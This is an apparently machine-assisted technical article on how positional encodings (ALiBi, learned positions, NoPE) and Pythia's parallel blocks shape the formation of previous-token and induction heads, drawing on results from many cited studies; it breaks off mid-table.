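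The two-point lead is large for this work, where replacing OSCAR with the Pile raised accuracy by about one point. But Le Scao and colleagues give one score per encoding and don't estimate how much scores would vary between repeated runs, and Press, who designed ALiBi, was a co-author. The other three encodings score within half a point of each other, so their order means little. The comparison also measures only task accuracy after training, so it doesn't show how any of these models attend or when their circuits formed.

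### Attending one token back

When content scores are equal, a token at distance D gets a share (1 − e^(−m)) e^(−mD) of a head's attention, where m is the head's slope. In BLOOM's steepest head, the current token gets 51%, the previous one 25% and the one before that 12%. The previous token's share cannot exceed one quarter at any slope, so no other slope would give it noticeably more.

A rotary head can attend most strongly to the previous token even when its queries and keys are the same for every token. In an ALiBi head, constant queries and keys give every token the same content score, so the current token always scores highest because it has no distance penalty. For an ALiBi head to attend most strongly to the previous token, the content score must be lower for the current token than for the previous one.

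A first-layer head can shift attention to the previous token by learning to score a key low whenever it comes from the same token as the query. This is possible because queries and keys in that layer depend only on the token itself, even with BLOOM's extra embedding LayerNorm. Lowering the current token's score by 3 nats raises the previous token's share of attention to 48%, and removing the current token altogether raises it to 51%. The method fails on doubled words such as "very very good", where the head at the second "very" also suppresses the first.

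The steepest head can reach at most 51% without help from content. The previous token gets about twice the weight of the one before it, and training cannot change that ratio because the slope is fixed. A rotary head can sharpen its peak by lengthening its queries and keys. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a head in Pythia-410M with a previous-token score of 0.95. An ALiBi head could exceed 51% only if earlier layers had written information into the residual stream that distinguishes one position from the next.

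An induction circuit may still work with blurred attention. Suppose "Mira Voss wrote" occurs in the middle of a long text. At "Voss", the steepest head copies about half of its signal from "Mira", and at "wrote" only a quarter. If the later induction head scores the match at "Voss" at 10 nats, it scores "wrote" at about 5, and the softmax gives "Voss" roughly 150 times the attention. But the induction head needs larger weights than it would with a clean copy, because only half of the signal it matches is present.

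Trained ALiBi models do contain previous-token heads. *The Same But Different* (2024) studies how BLOOM-560M picks the right name to end a sentence that mentions two people, in English and in Chinese. It identifies previous-token heads and induction heads among the components involved, and confirms their attention patterns on random tokens. The previous-token heads in ALiBi models seem to work differently from those in rotary models. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* ranks the heads of each model by a spectral score that is sensitive to rotation. The five strongest previous-token heads rank in the top fifth of heads in rotary models, but in the bottom quarter in models with ALiBi or learned positions. This fits the argument that ALiBi heads have to find the previous token in a different way, though it doesn't show that they do so by suppressing the current token.

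### Matching a repeated token at a distance

Induction heads have the opposite problem, because the token they need to attend to can be far away. If a match can overcome a penalty of up to 5 nats, ten of the heads in a 16-head layer (numbers 7 to 16) can reach a match 50 tokens back. At 1,000 tokens only head 16 can, with a penalty of 3.9 nats. In BLOOM's 32-head models, 19 heads per layer can reach a match at 50 tokens and 2 can at 1,000.

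Five nats is only an illustrative value, since a head in BLOOM can learn larger queries and keys, which produce stronger matches and extend its reach. Each extra nat extends the reach by 1/m tokens, where m is the head's slope. This is 256 tokens in the flattest head and fewer than two in the steepest. To look back 1,000 tokens, head 1 would need a match of 707 nats, which rules it out in practice. Head 15 needs only slightly more than head 16 to reach that far.

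ALiBi also penalizes the tokens that compete with the target, which makes nearby matches easier to pick out. If every other token scores zero on content, a head at position 2,000 with no position encoding needs a content score of 7.6 nats to put half its attention on one matching token. That score is the same at any distance, because the match competes on equal terms with about 2,000 other tokens. With ALiBi and a match 50 tokens back, head 11 needs only 4.9 nats, because most other tokens are too far away to compete. At 1,000 tokens, even the flattest head needs 9.5 nats. The break-even distance for that head is about 525 tokens, beyond which ALiBi makes a match harder to pick out.

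ALiBi's distance penalty can change the result of a prefix-matching test on BLOOM. A test that repeats a block of 50 random tokens puts the target 49 tokens back, where the penalty is below 5 nats for ten heads per layer. If the block has 1,000 tokens, a head that easily passed the short test may fail because the penalty is larger, even though its ability to match hasn't changed. But ALiBi rules out one source of false positives found in rotary models. A head that ignores content cannot favour a fixed distance of 49 tokens, because its attention always falls with distance.

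### Heads that settle on the first token

Many of the heads with the longest reach put most of their attention on the first token, at least on the diagnostic prompt that Schallon (2026) ran through four BLOOM models in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*. Schallon counted a head as collapsed if it gave more than half its attention, on average, to the first token.

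| Model | Heads per layer | Share of heads collapsed | Heads most affected, counted from 1 | Their slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 16 | 44% | 10 to 16 | 0.031 to 0.0039 |
| BLOOM-1b7 | 16 | 36% | 10 to 16 | 0.031 to 0.0039 |
| BLOOM-3B | 32 | 38% | 21 to 31 | 0.026 to 0.0046 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 32 | 31% | 22 to 31 | 0.022 to 0.0046 |

The heads' first-token shares are either near zero or above 0.8, so a somewhat different threshold would give similar counts. In BLOOM-1b7, 139 of the 384 heads had collapsed, and 108 of these were among heads 10 to 16 in the middle layers.

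The affected heads have some of the flattest slopes in the model, although Schallon mistakenly blames the steepest ones. The paper's own appendix lists a slope of 0.7071 for the first head and 0.0039 for the last. Under ALiBi the first token is the farthest away and gets the largest penalty, but the appendix also mistakenly treats it as having none. The confusion may come from BLOOM's code, which adds the slope times the token's position to the logit, while the formula subtracts the slope times the distance. The code gives the first token a bias of zero and every later token a bonus, but the result after the softmax is the same.

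With the slopes ordered correctly, the pattern can be explained as an ordinary attention sink, like those that form in Pythia and OLMo. At position 50, the penalty for attending to the first token is 0.2 nats for the flattest head and 35 nats for the steepest. Only the flat heads can attend to the first token with little penalty, while a steep head whose query matches no token in particular puts half its attention on the current token anyway. This explanation is also an inference, and it doesn't account for why the affected band stops one head short of the flattest in the two 32-head models.

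The collapsed heads are therefore mostly the ones that could match a token hundreds of positions back. BLOOM may still use them for induction, because an induction head has nothing to match on a prompt without repeated phrases and could look like a collapsed head there. Schallon states that the results are stable across prompts but reports only one diagnostic prompt, and doesn't test the heads on repeated text.

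Schallon then tried to repair BLOOM-1b7 by resetting the query, key and value weights of the collapsed heads to random values and retraining them. This raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training text but rose from 21.5 to 28.8 on twelve other prompts. A version retrained on general web text predicted held-out web text better than the original model did, but did worse on the twelve prompts. So the retraining changed where the heads attend, but much of the gain could come from adapting to new text.

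When Schallon trained the collapsed heads without resetting them, none recovered in 15 passes through the data. If flat heads settle on the first token early in pre-training and stay there, fewer are left to learn long-range matching, which could affect when circuits form. But this was a short run with a low learning rate on a small corpus, so it is weak evidence about what a head can still learn during pre-training.

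### When the penalty rounds attention to zero

A large enough penalty makes an attention weight too small for the computer to store. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) calculated in *When Attention Goes Blind* that in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the exponential in the softmax becomes exactly zero for inputs below about −92.2. In 32-bit format, the limit is about −103.3. Between −87.3 and these limits, the computer still stores a number, but with reduced precision.

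For BLOOM-560M, they list a cut-off of 124 tokens in the steepest head and 22,358 in the flattest, assuming content scores of zero. These distances correspond to the −87.3 threshold. The −92.2 threshold they give for bfloat16 would put the cut-offs at 131 and about 23,600 tokens, which hardly affects the conclusion. They calculate that 36.6% of the attention weights across the sixteen heads have become zero at the end of a 2,048-token text.

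This rounding should do little harm by itself. A penalty of 87 nats already shrinks a weight to about 10^(−38), so the head could not have used that token anyway. Schröder and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the rounding could matter more in training, because an exact zero passes back no gradient and so gives the head no signal to attend further away. However, the gradient through a weight of 10^(−38) is also close to zero, and the contributions of nearby tokens would far outweigh it.

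In three pretrained models (BLOOM-560M and 7-billion-parameter models from the Falcon-RW and MPT families), the measured share of values rounded to zero closely matched the calculation. That share had no visible relation to perplexity, which stayed low up to the training length of 2,048 tokens and began to spike at around 1.5 times that length.

An induction circuit could solve two retrieval tests, the passkey test and the needle test, because the right answer in both is whatever followed the same words earlier. In the passkey test, a prompt states a pass phrase twice, continues with filler sentences and ends with the words that introduced the phrase. In the needle test, one sentence containing the phrase sits inside an ordinary document. Within its training length, BLOOM-560M had an accuracy of 0.93 on the passkey test and 0.45 on the needle test, averaged over a range of distances, so it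 can evidently copy across long gaps when the surrounding text is simple.

### The same small model with different slopes

Schröder and colleagues also trained models of 148 million parameters from scratch, with 30 layers of nine heads and a context of 2,048 tokens. They trained each configuration on the same 20 billion tokens in the same order, with three random seeds. One configuration used RoPE, and the others used ALiBi with various slopes. The table's slope ranges for the steep, flat and wide versions are approximate, calculated from the cut-off distances. Schröder and colleagues call the flat version "safe".

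| Encoding | Slopes | Validation loss | Passkey, within 2,048 tokens | Needle, within 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | – | 2.842 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| ALiBi, default | 0.71 to 0.0039 | 2.846 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| ALiBi, clamped | 0.71 to 0.0039 | 2.847 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ALiBi, steep | 0.7 to 0.2 | 2.994 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| ALiBi, flat | 0.04 to 0.02 | 2.876 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| ALiBi, wide | 5.5 to 0.02 | 2.853 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

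RoPE and default ALiBi reached nearly the same loss, but the ALiBi models were much better at retrieval. Beyond the training length, the RoPE models failed both tests completely, while the ALiBi models still scored 0.20 on the needle test. The distance penalty therefore doesn't stop a model from learning to copy across hundreds of tokens. These runs also give some reason to doubt that BigScience's result is general, because on standard benchmarks ALiBi did better on common-sense tasks and slightly worse on question answering and language tasks.

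The clamped version is the cleanest test of rounding. Its only change is to cap the penalty at 87 nats, so that distance alone can't reduce any weight to zero. It did no better than default ALiBi on either test, and its passkey results varied widely between seeds. Rounding therefore seems harmless at this scale, and the slopes have larger effects.

The flat version is a problem for the 51% limit. With slopes of 0.04 or less, its steepest head could put only about 4% of its attention on the previous token by distance alone, even if it suppressed the current token. These models still scored 0.98 on the passkey test. If they solve it with an induction circuit, they must find the previous token some other way, perhaps with help from the causal mask. Their loss was 0.03 higher than with the default slopes, so lacking steep heads made them only slightly worse.

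The wide version has the opposite advantage, since its steepest head could put more than 99% of its attention on the previous token once it suppressed the current one. Loss was no lower than with the default slopes, so a sharper local head appears to help little. However, the wide set also lacks the very flat slopes, and the two effects are hard to separate.

In the steep version, every head's penalty is at least 87 nats at a distance of 512 tokens, but the models scored 0.84 on the passkey test over distances up to 2,048. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to layers passing information along in stages, which would let the whole model reach further than a single head. The needle test, which has ordinary text in between, was harder. Models with the three altered sets of slopes scored between 0.44 and 0.48 on it, against 0.68 for the default set, the only one with slopes below 0.02. Schröder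 and colleagues conclude that the very flat heads do the retrieving, as the arithmetic for BLOOM would suggest, but they did not examine individual heads to confirm it.

### What this implies for timing

ALiBi should give previous-token attention a head start. Content scores are small before training, so the steepest head in every layer already gives about a quarter of its attention to the previous token. An untrained rotary head has no such bias. A BLOOM model can therefore learn to use the previous token from the start of training, and its previous-token score should climb from about 0.25 to roughly 0.5, without the sharp rise from near zero that a rotary model may show.

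How much this speeds up induction depends on which half of the circuit takes longer to learn. If it is the matching step, as seems likely under RoPE, learning the other half earlier will not help much. But ALiBi could make short-range matching easier too, because it doesn't rotate any dimensions of the queries and keys, so all of them can compare content, and because distant tokens compete less for attention.

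Induction over short gaps should form no later in an ALiBi model than in an otherwise identical rotary one, and possibly earlier. Induction over long gaps should lag behind, because it needs stronger matches and few heads can provide it. Researchers could test this by measuring the same checkpoints with repeated blocks of 50 and of 1,000 tokens. Under ALiBi, the score for the longer block should rise later, and mainly in the heads with the smallest distance penalties. These predictions are all inferences. In the 148-million-parameter runs, ALiBi was already ahead at long-range retrieval after 20 billion tokens, so any lag must have ended by then.

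No published study appears to have measured induction heads across BLOOM's checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used checkpoints of a 1B BLOOM model to study how it learns subject–verb agreement. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks induction heads in Pythia 1B and two OLMo models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks them in seven Pythia models, where they appear at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. If induction heads in the 1.1B BLOOM model form after a similar number of tokens, they form between its first two public checkpoints, so these checkpoints cannot show whether short-range induction came first.

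## Learned positions and no positions: what the model must build itself

RoPE and ALiBi both put the distance between two tokens into the attention logit from the first training step. GPT-2 and its replications instead add a trained vector to each token embedding, one for each of 1,024 positions. These vectors start as random numbers, so nothing in them marks position 7 as a neighbour of position 8, and the model has to learn this from text. A model with no positional encoding (NoPE) has no position vectors and must infer the order of tokens from the causal mask.

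### Finding the neighbour of a random vector

Write e(i) for the embedding of the token at position i and p(i) for its position vector. If W combines a head's query and key matrices, then a first-layer head in GPT-2 computes, apart from scaling, normalization and bias terms,

s(i, j) = (e(i) + p(i)) W (e(j) + p(j))

Multiplying this out gives one term that compares the two tokens, e(i) W e(j), one that compares the two positions, p(i) W p(j), and two mixed terms. A previous-token head needs the position term to be largest at j = i − 1, whatever the tokens are. W therefore has to map each position's vector to one that matches the vector one place earlier.

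If the position vectors stayed random, W would have to store 1,023 separate pairs of neighbours. Learning is easier if the vectors take on a regular structure. Suppose two dimensions of p(i) hold cos iθ and sin iθ. Rotating any position's vector back by θ then gives the previous position's vector, and the position term becomes cos((i − j − 1)θ). A rotary head can produce the same curve, but here the model has to learn both the vectors and the rotation.

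In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with 32 positions on a task that requires an induction circuit. In the finished model, the largest entries of the first layer's position term linked each position to the one before it, so training can find this solution. GPT-2 has far more positions to learn. Each occurs only once per sequence, so a GPT-2 replication with 512 sequences per update gets only 512 examples of position 700 each time. A rotary head needs the same angle at every position, so about half a million positions per update help to set it.

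### What GPT-2's first layer learned

Trained GPT-2 also uses a simpler method, in which two position terms in the first layer's attention logits favour nearby tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues found these terms in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) by splitting the logits into token and position terms, using only the model's weights.

One of these terms comes from the bias that GPT-2 adds to every query. It depends only on the key's position and rises almost steadily through the text. Because of the causal mask, the most recent tokens get the highest scores, much as they do under ALiBi. The other term compares the two position vectors and rises and falls in waves. At position 500, the softmax of their sum puts most of the weight on the last few tokens and nearly removes the waves. Of the two heads examined most closely, attention on real text matched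 this prediction in head 7 but not in head 1, perhaps because head 1 also gives much more weight to tokens identical to the current one.

A score that rises with position is easier to learn than a map between neighbouring positions, because the causal mask already hides later tokens. But the current token then scores highest, so the head must also learn to suppress it, as an ALiBi head must. This may be why *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* found that the strongest previous-token heads rank low on its rotation-sensitive score in both kinds of model.

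Some attention to the previous token depends on content rather than position. Head 7 gives high token scores to pairs that form a word, such as "iens" attending to "sap" in "sapiens". Such a head will have a higher previous-token score on ordinary text than on random tokens, so random tokens are the better test of whether a GPT-2 model has learned to attend by position.

### Copying a position instead of a token

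GPT-2's position vectors are part of the residual stream, so heads can copy them from one place to another just as they copy information about tokens. This makes a second kind of induction circuit possible. The table shows how each kind would continue "Mira Voss wrote that Mira".

| Step | Copying the previous token | Copying a position |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | At position 2 ("Voss"), attends one place back and copies "Mira" | At position 5 (the second "Mira"), attends to the first "Mira" and copies p(1) |
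| Stream afterwards | Position 2 holds "Voss" and "the token before was Mira" | Position 5 holds "Mira" and "the earlier copy was at position 1" |
| Later head, at position 5 | Looks for a position whose previous token was "Mira" | Turns p(1) into p(2) and looks for position 2 |
| Outcome | Attends to "Voss" and raises its probability | The same |

Researchers call the token-copying route K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. They call the position-copying route Q-composition because that output enters the later head's query. According to *induction heads illustrated*, an Alignment Forum walkthrough of these circuits, heads that copy positions seem to form less easily, because they have to move positional information between tokens and then calculate with it.

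Both routes require the model to represent which positions are neighbours, but the position-copying route has no previous-token head. A prefix-matching test can't distinguish the routes, because the later head attends to the same target in both. Switching off the model's previous-token heads can distinguish them. If induction still works, the model may be copying positions.

RoPE and ALiBi don't offer this route directly, because they add no position information to the values. A first-layer head that attends from the second "Mira" to the first can copy back only the token's identity, "Mira", which position 5 already has. *induction heads illustrated* makes the same argument about models that add position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys. It adds that such a model could still copy positions if it first computed them itself, but reports no known evidence that any model does this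 for induction.

### Order from the causal mask

A model can work out positions because the causal mask lets position i attend to exactly i tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over them, and the first token has a value of 1 in some dimension where all the others have 0, the head's output in that dimension is 1/i, which identifies the position.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a NoPE model can recover absolute positions, and that later layers can use them to compute logits that depend on relative distance. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will produce them. In the example above, 1/i also becomes less useful for telling neighboring positions apart later in a text. It changes by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only 0.000001 between positions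 1,000 and 1,001.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, by Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), provided the original evidence that training does find a solution. They trained four 1.3-billion-parameter models on part of the Pile. Perplexity was 13.10 with no position encoding, 13.05 with learned positions, 12.93 with fixed sine and cosine vectors, and 12.51 with ALiBi. When they shuffled the text before a chosen token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to 11 for the model with no encoding, so that model relies on word order.

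To find where the position information arises, Haviv and colleagues trained small networks to predict a token's position from the residual stream after each layer. The NoPE model started with no position information but had some within four layers. By the middle layer, the predictions were about as accurate as those for the model with learned positions. They were less accurate for later tokens, as expected if the model uses something like 1/i. The NoPE model also appeared to hold more information about absolute position than the ALiBi model, which has less need to compute it.

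Haviv and colleagues suggested that the causal mask was the source of position information, and tested this on masked language models, which fill in blanks and attend in both directions. Without a positional encoding, a masked model had a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 with each of the three encodings.

Some position information is present even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that probes could estimate positions in a randomly initialized causal model with random input vectors, and that the estimates improved with more layers. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) point out in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that neighbouring positions have similar outputs because they average over almost the same tokens. They measured how often the nearer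 of two earlier positions was also the more similar, which would happen half the time by chance. In untrained six-layer models, this share rose from just under 0.5 in the embeddings to at least 0.97 after the first layer.

Their inputs had at most 22 tokens, and the signal is much weaker in long texts. If attention is spread evenly and the token vectors are unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at position i and an earlier position j is √(j/i). At position 1,000, the similarity is 0.9995 with the previous position and 0.9990 with the one before it. A previous-token head would have to learn to amplify that difference.

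A NoPE model also needs more depth for induction. Its first-layer queries and keys depend only on the tokens, so no head there can pick out the previous token in random text. The previous-token head must be in layer 2 or later and the induction head in layer 3 or later, one layer deeper than GPT-2 or Pythia requires. But once the first layer has written positions into the residual stream, later heads can in principle use the position-copying route. The same applies to rotary and ALiBi models that work out positions in this way.

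Among the families compared here, only SmolLM3 drops position encoding in some layers (every fourth one). Its rotary layers can provide previous-token heads, while its NoPE layers can match content at any distance without interference from rotation, so there is no reason to expect the delay that a fully NoPE model might have.

### Stronger and weaker position vectors

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of learned positions in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*. They trained five versions of GPT-2 small for 4,000 iterations on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each version multiplied the position vectors by a fixed magnitude before adding them to the token embeddings. A magnitude of 1 gives ordinary GPT-2, and 0 removes the position encoding.

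| Magnitude | Average induction score | Induction heads (of 144) | Score × heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | 25 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 20 | 0.048 |
| 1.5 | 0.0038 | 15 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 13 | 0.072 |

The average covers only the heads that count as induction heads, and the last column is calculated from the two before it. Mistry and colleagues conclude that stronger positions raise the induction score, and this holds from 0.5 upwards. The number of heads falls over the same range, so induction seems to become concentrated in fewer, stronger heads. The product of the number of heads and their average score rises at every step.

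The zero setting gives little sign of induction. Mistry and colleagues repeated a block of 500 random tokens and compared each head's attention at 21 offsets around the earlier copy of the current token. They counted a head as an induction head if its attention was highest at the token right after that copy. About 7 of 144 heads would pass this test by chance, and 4 passed before training, so the 6 that passed after training without positions are not evidence of a circuit. Their average score was 0.0010, only slightly above the 0.0007 that evenly spread attention would give.

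All the scores in this experiment are low. A perfect head would score about 0.5, and even the strongest setting reached only about 1% of that. When Mistry and colleagues trained ordinary GPT-2 small on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, the average score reached 0.05. The effect of position strength could look different in models with well-developed induction heads. Perplexity was between 19.7 and 19.8 at every magnitude, so the changes in induction had almost no effect on overall prediction.

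The scores in the table were measured after training, so they don't show whether stronger positions make induction heads appear sooner. The magnitude multiplies the effect of every update to the position vectors, so it may change how quickly the model learns positions as well as how strongly it uses them. With one model per setting, some of the differences could be due to chance.

Mistry and colleagues found that the position vectors became more correlated with one another during training, which confirms that the model has to learn this structure. They also describe the correlations as growing with magnitude. But in one of their examples, the vectors at magnitude 1 took 2,000 iterations to reach the pattern that those at magnitude 0.5 reached after 1,000, which suggests the opposite.

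In the run with ordinary positions, the number of induction heads rose from 3 to 19 between iterations 500 and 1,000. These heads' preference for recent tokens first became clear in the same interval, so the measurements are too far apart to show which change came first.

### Which part of the circuit forms first

Muşat and colleagues derived an order for a simplified model. As in the proof by Cheng and colleagues for RoPE, the model reads N items, each followed by its label, and must then give the label of one item that appears again at the end. Three numbers, all starting at zero, describe the circuit:

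- α is how strongly each label attends to the item before it, which is the previous-token step.
- β is how strongly the final item matches the label that has copied the same item.
- γ is how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved.

They prove that γ passes one half first, then β, then α, so the previous-token step comes last. γ takes time proportional to N to reach one half, while β and α take time proportional to N².

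At the start, both layers spread their attention evenly. The model retrieves an average of the whole list, which includes the right label, so increasing γ helps immediately. The matching step can develop next because even an untrained first layer copies a little of each item onto the labels after it. Each label averages over all the tokens up to its own position, so the label right after an item holds a larger share of that item than later labels do. Once β has grown, sharper attention to the previous token brings a large improvement, and α rises quickly.

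This is the opposite of the order predicted for rotary models, where the previous-token head should come first. The difference may come from the task, since attending to the previous token helps only with induction in the simplified model, while in ordinary text it also helps predict the next word from the last two. The theorem also concerns weights rather than attention scores. While the first layer copies only a weak signal, the matching step can't put much attention on its target, so the previous-token and prefix-matching scores might rise together even though the matching weights developed first.

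This proof uses fixed position vectors that are at right angles to one another and in separate dimensions from the tokens. Each label's vector is a fixed rearrangement of its item's vector, so the single number α can link every label to its item. GPT-2 has to learn the position vectors and how neighbours are related, and it has to separate position from token content in the same dimensions. The proof leaves out this work, so it can't show how much time learned positions add.

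Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, make position even easier to learn. Their model uses a penalty like ALiBi's, but its slope is trainable and the head can't attend to the current token. As the slope grows, nearly all attention moves to the previous token, so training can form a previous-token head by adjusting one number. BLOOM's slopes are fixed, so it can't learn the head this way. The analysis also trains the first layer before the second, so the previous-token head forms first by assumption.

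Its second stage is more informative about learning speed. In this stage the model learns two rules at once, one that copies a token from a fixed distance and one that performs induction. It learns the fixed-distance rule quickly, while induction stays on a plateau before improving suddenly. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the delay. The induction rule makes up a smaller part of the loss, and its matching score is a product of two weights that both start near zero, so the gradient on each is weak. The distance penalty depends directly on one weight, so its gradient isn't weakened in this way.

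GPT-2's position term, p(i) W p(j), is also a product of learned query and key weights and two learned vectors. By the same reasoning, it should start slowly, although Wang and colleagues didn't analyse learned positions.

### A later start for induction

A GPT-2-style model must also learn position structure before induction can work well. Its previous-token heads should therefore form later than those of an otherwise identical rotary or ALiBi model, and those of a NoPE model later still. This is an inference, and the delay could be small, because the causal mask supplies a rough order before training and GPT-2 can favour recent tokens without learning the exact relation between all neighbours. If learning to match tokens takes longer than learning positions, the model could learn both at the same time, and its induction heads would appear no later than a rotary model's.

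Closely spaced GPT-2 checkpoints could show which step is slower. If the position vectors are still gaining structure when prefix-matching scores start to rise, learning positions may be delaying induction. If that structure settles much earlier, the matching step is more likely to be causing the delay. The near-matched GPT-2 and Pythia runs by Michaelov and colleagues have checkpoints spaced closely enough for this test, but a difference in timing between the two models could also come from Pythia's parallel blocks.

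## Parallel attention and MLP blocks in Pythia

A 12-layer GPT-2 model and a 12-layer Pythia model both contain 24 sublayers, but GPT-2 runs attention and the MLP in sequence within each layer, while Pythia runs them in parallel. In Pythia, an attention sublayer's output is therefore available only to MLPs in later layers.

### The two updates

In the table, x and y are again a layer's input and output, and N1 and N2 are LayerNorms, each with its own trained gain and bias.

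| Block | Update | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | h = x + Attention(N1(x)), then y = h + MLP(N2(h)) | GPT-2, BLOOM |
| Parallel, shared norm | y = x + Attention(N1(x)) + MLP(N1(x)) | GPT-J |
| Parallel, separate norms | y = x + Attention(N1(x)) + MLP(N2(x)) | GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia |

With separate norms, the only change from the sequential block is the MLP's input. Write a for the attention output and F(x) for MLP(N2(x)). The sequential MLP then contributes F(x + a), while the parallel one contributes F(x). Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, derive the leading term of this difference for small updates:

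F(x + a) − F(x) ≈ F′(x) a

Here F′(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F at x. The difference is small if attention's output is small, or if that output lies in directions that barely affect the MLP's output.

*Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) attributes the success of parallel blocks to the first condition, because the attention output has a small norm compared with the residual stream. But a vector with a small norm can still activate an MLP neuron if it aligns with the neuron's input weights.

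### From GPT-J to Pythia

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki introduced the parallel block in 2021 with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In 2022, EleutherAI used it for GPT-NeoX-20B and Google used it for PaLM. Pythia, released in 2023, also uses it.

In GPT-J, both sublayers of a block share one norm. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team meant to copy this, but an oversight in their code gave each sublayer its own norm, and they noticed too late to restart training. In later small-scale experiments, the extra norm made no difference to performance. This is unsurprising, because both norms standardize the same vector and differ only in gain and bias, which the weights and biases of the next linear layer can absorb.

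EleutherAI trained Pythia with the same codebase, and the parameter counts show that Pythia kept separate norms for attention and the MLP. Biderman and colleagues list 18,915,328 non-embedding parameters for the 70M model, which is exactly the total with two norms in each of the six layers, one norm after the last layer, and biases in every linear layer. Sharing one norm within each layer would reduce the total by 6,144. PaLM appears to share one norm, since *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) describes the parallel block as giving both sublayers the same normalized input.

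The developers chose parallel blocks for speed. When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs can each hold a slice of every weight matrix, so each computes only part of the attention output. In a sequential block, the GPUs have to add these parts together before the MLP can start. This operation is called an all-reduce, and the MLP output needs a second one. In a parallel block, each GPU first adds its own parts of the two outputs, so the forward pass needs only one all-reduce per layer. Black and colleagues report that this raised throughput by 15% in the codebase used for GPT-J.

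This advantage matters little for a 70-million-parameter model, which fits easily on one GPU. Biderman and colleagues used parallel blocks there anyway because they wanted the same design at every size.

### What the change costs in performance

In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues report that parallel and sequential models had comparable loss curves early in training. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) found that parallel blocks did not measurably worsen perplexity or zero-shot performance, and cites PaLM for the same result. However, Biderman and colleagues cite both PaLM and GPT-NeoX-20B for the claim that parallel blocks hurt models below 6 billion parameters. Black and colleagues do not mention this effect in their section on parallel layers.

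The two accounts of PaLM are compatible if parallel blocks reduce quality less as models grow. Summaries of PaLM's ablation usually report a small loss of quality at 8 billion parameters and none at 62 billion, but don't give loss values. If they are right, the loss of quality disappears somewhere above 8 billion parameters rather than at 6 billion.

Biderman and colleagues were surprised to find that Pythia performed about as well as OPT models of the same size, even at the smallest scales. This is weak evidence about parallel blocks, because OPT also differs from Pythia in position encoding and training data.

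Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, directly compared sequential and parallel blocks in GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters and 36 layers, trained on OpenWebText. Perplexity was 17.75 with sequential blocks and 17.80 with parallel ones, a difference of about 0.003 in loss. The average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, fell from 48.5 with sequential blocks to 45.9 with parallel ones.

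The drop on SuperGLUE is less reliable than the change in perplexity, although it looks more serious. Kim and colleagues trained only one model per design, so they give no error bars. Several of the tasks are yes-or-no questions on which both models score close to 50%, and the parallel model did better on two of the eight tasks. Training time fell from 13.2 to 8.6 days, a much larger saving than 15%, because the four GPUs had a slow connection and spent much of their time exchanging data.

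Kim and colleagues also tested their own design, FAL, which gives every MLP the first layer's attention output along with its own layer's input. It trained as fast as the parallel model and reached a perplexity of 17.55, better than the sequential model. At 1.5 billion parameters, FAL's perplexity was 14.23 and the sequential model's was 14.72.

FAL restores the link from attention to MLP in the first layer, where a parallel MLP otherwise has no context. Its success suggests that parallel MLPs lack early context more than anything else. But FAL also gives every later MLP a second copy of the same signal, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain comes from the first layer.

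### Cutting the link in a trained model

A model trained with sequential blocks depends on the link much more than the training comparison suggests. Mudarisov and colleagues measured this dependence for each layer of several trained models:

C = |F(x + a) − F(x)| / |F(x)|

A score near zero means the MLP gives almost the same output whether or not it receives the new attention output. Layers were then converted to parallel blocks without retraining, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring layers.

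| Model | Layers converted | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 18 with the lowest scores | 0.02 |
| GPT-2-large | 4 with the highest scores | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 with the lowest scores | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 with the highest scores | 0.71 |

Half of GPT-2-large's 36 layers therefore barely use the link, while a few rely on it heavily. Converting four sensitive layers after training raised the loss by 0.29. In the models of the same size and depth that Kim and colleagues trained, making all 36 layers parallel from the start raised the loss by only about 0.003. A model that never has the link evidently learns to perform most of the same computation in other ways. Circuit studies of Pythia should therefore find familiar computations in different places rather than missing.

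### Paths through two layers

A1 and M1 are the attention and MLP sublayers of the first layer, and A2 and M2 are those of the second. An arrow means that one sublayer reads what another wrote to the residual stream.

| Sublayers on the path | In both designs | Only with sequential blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | input straight to output | – |
| 1 | A1; M1; A2; M2 | – |
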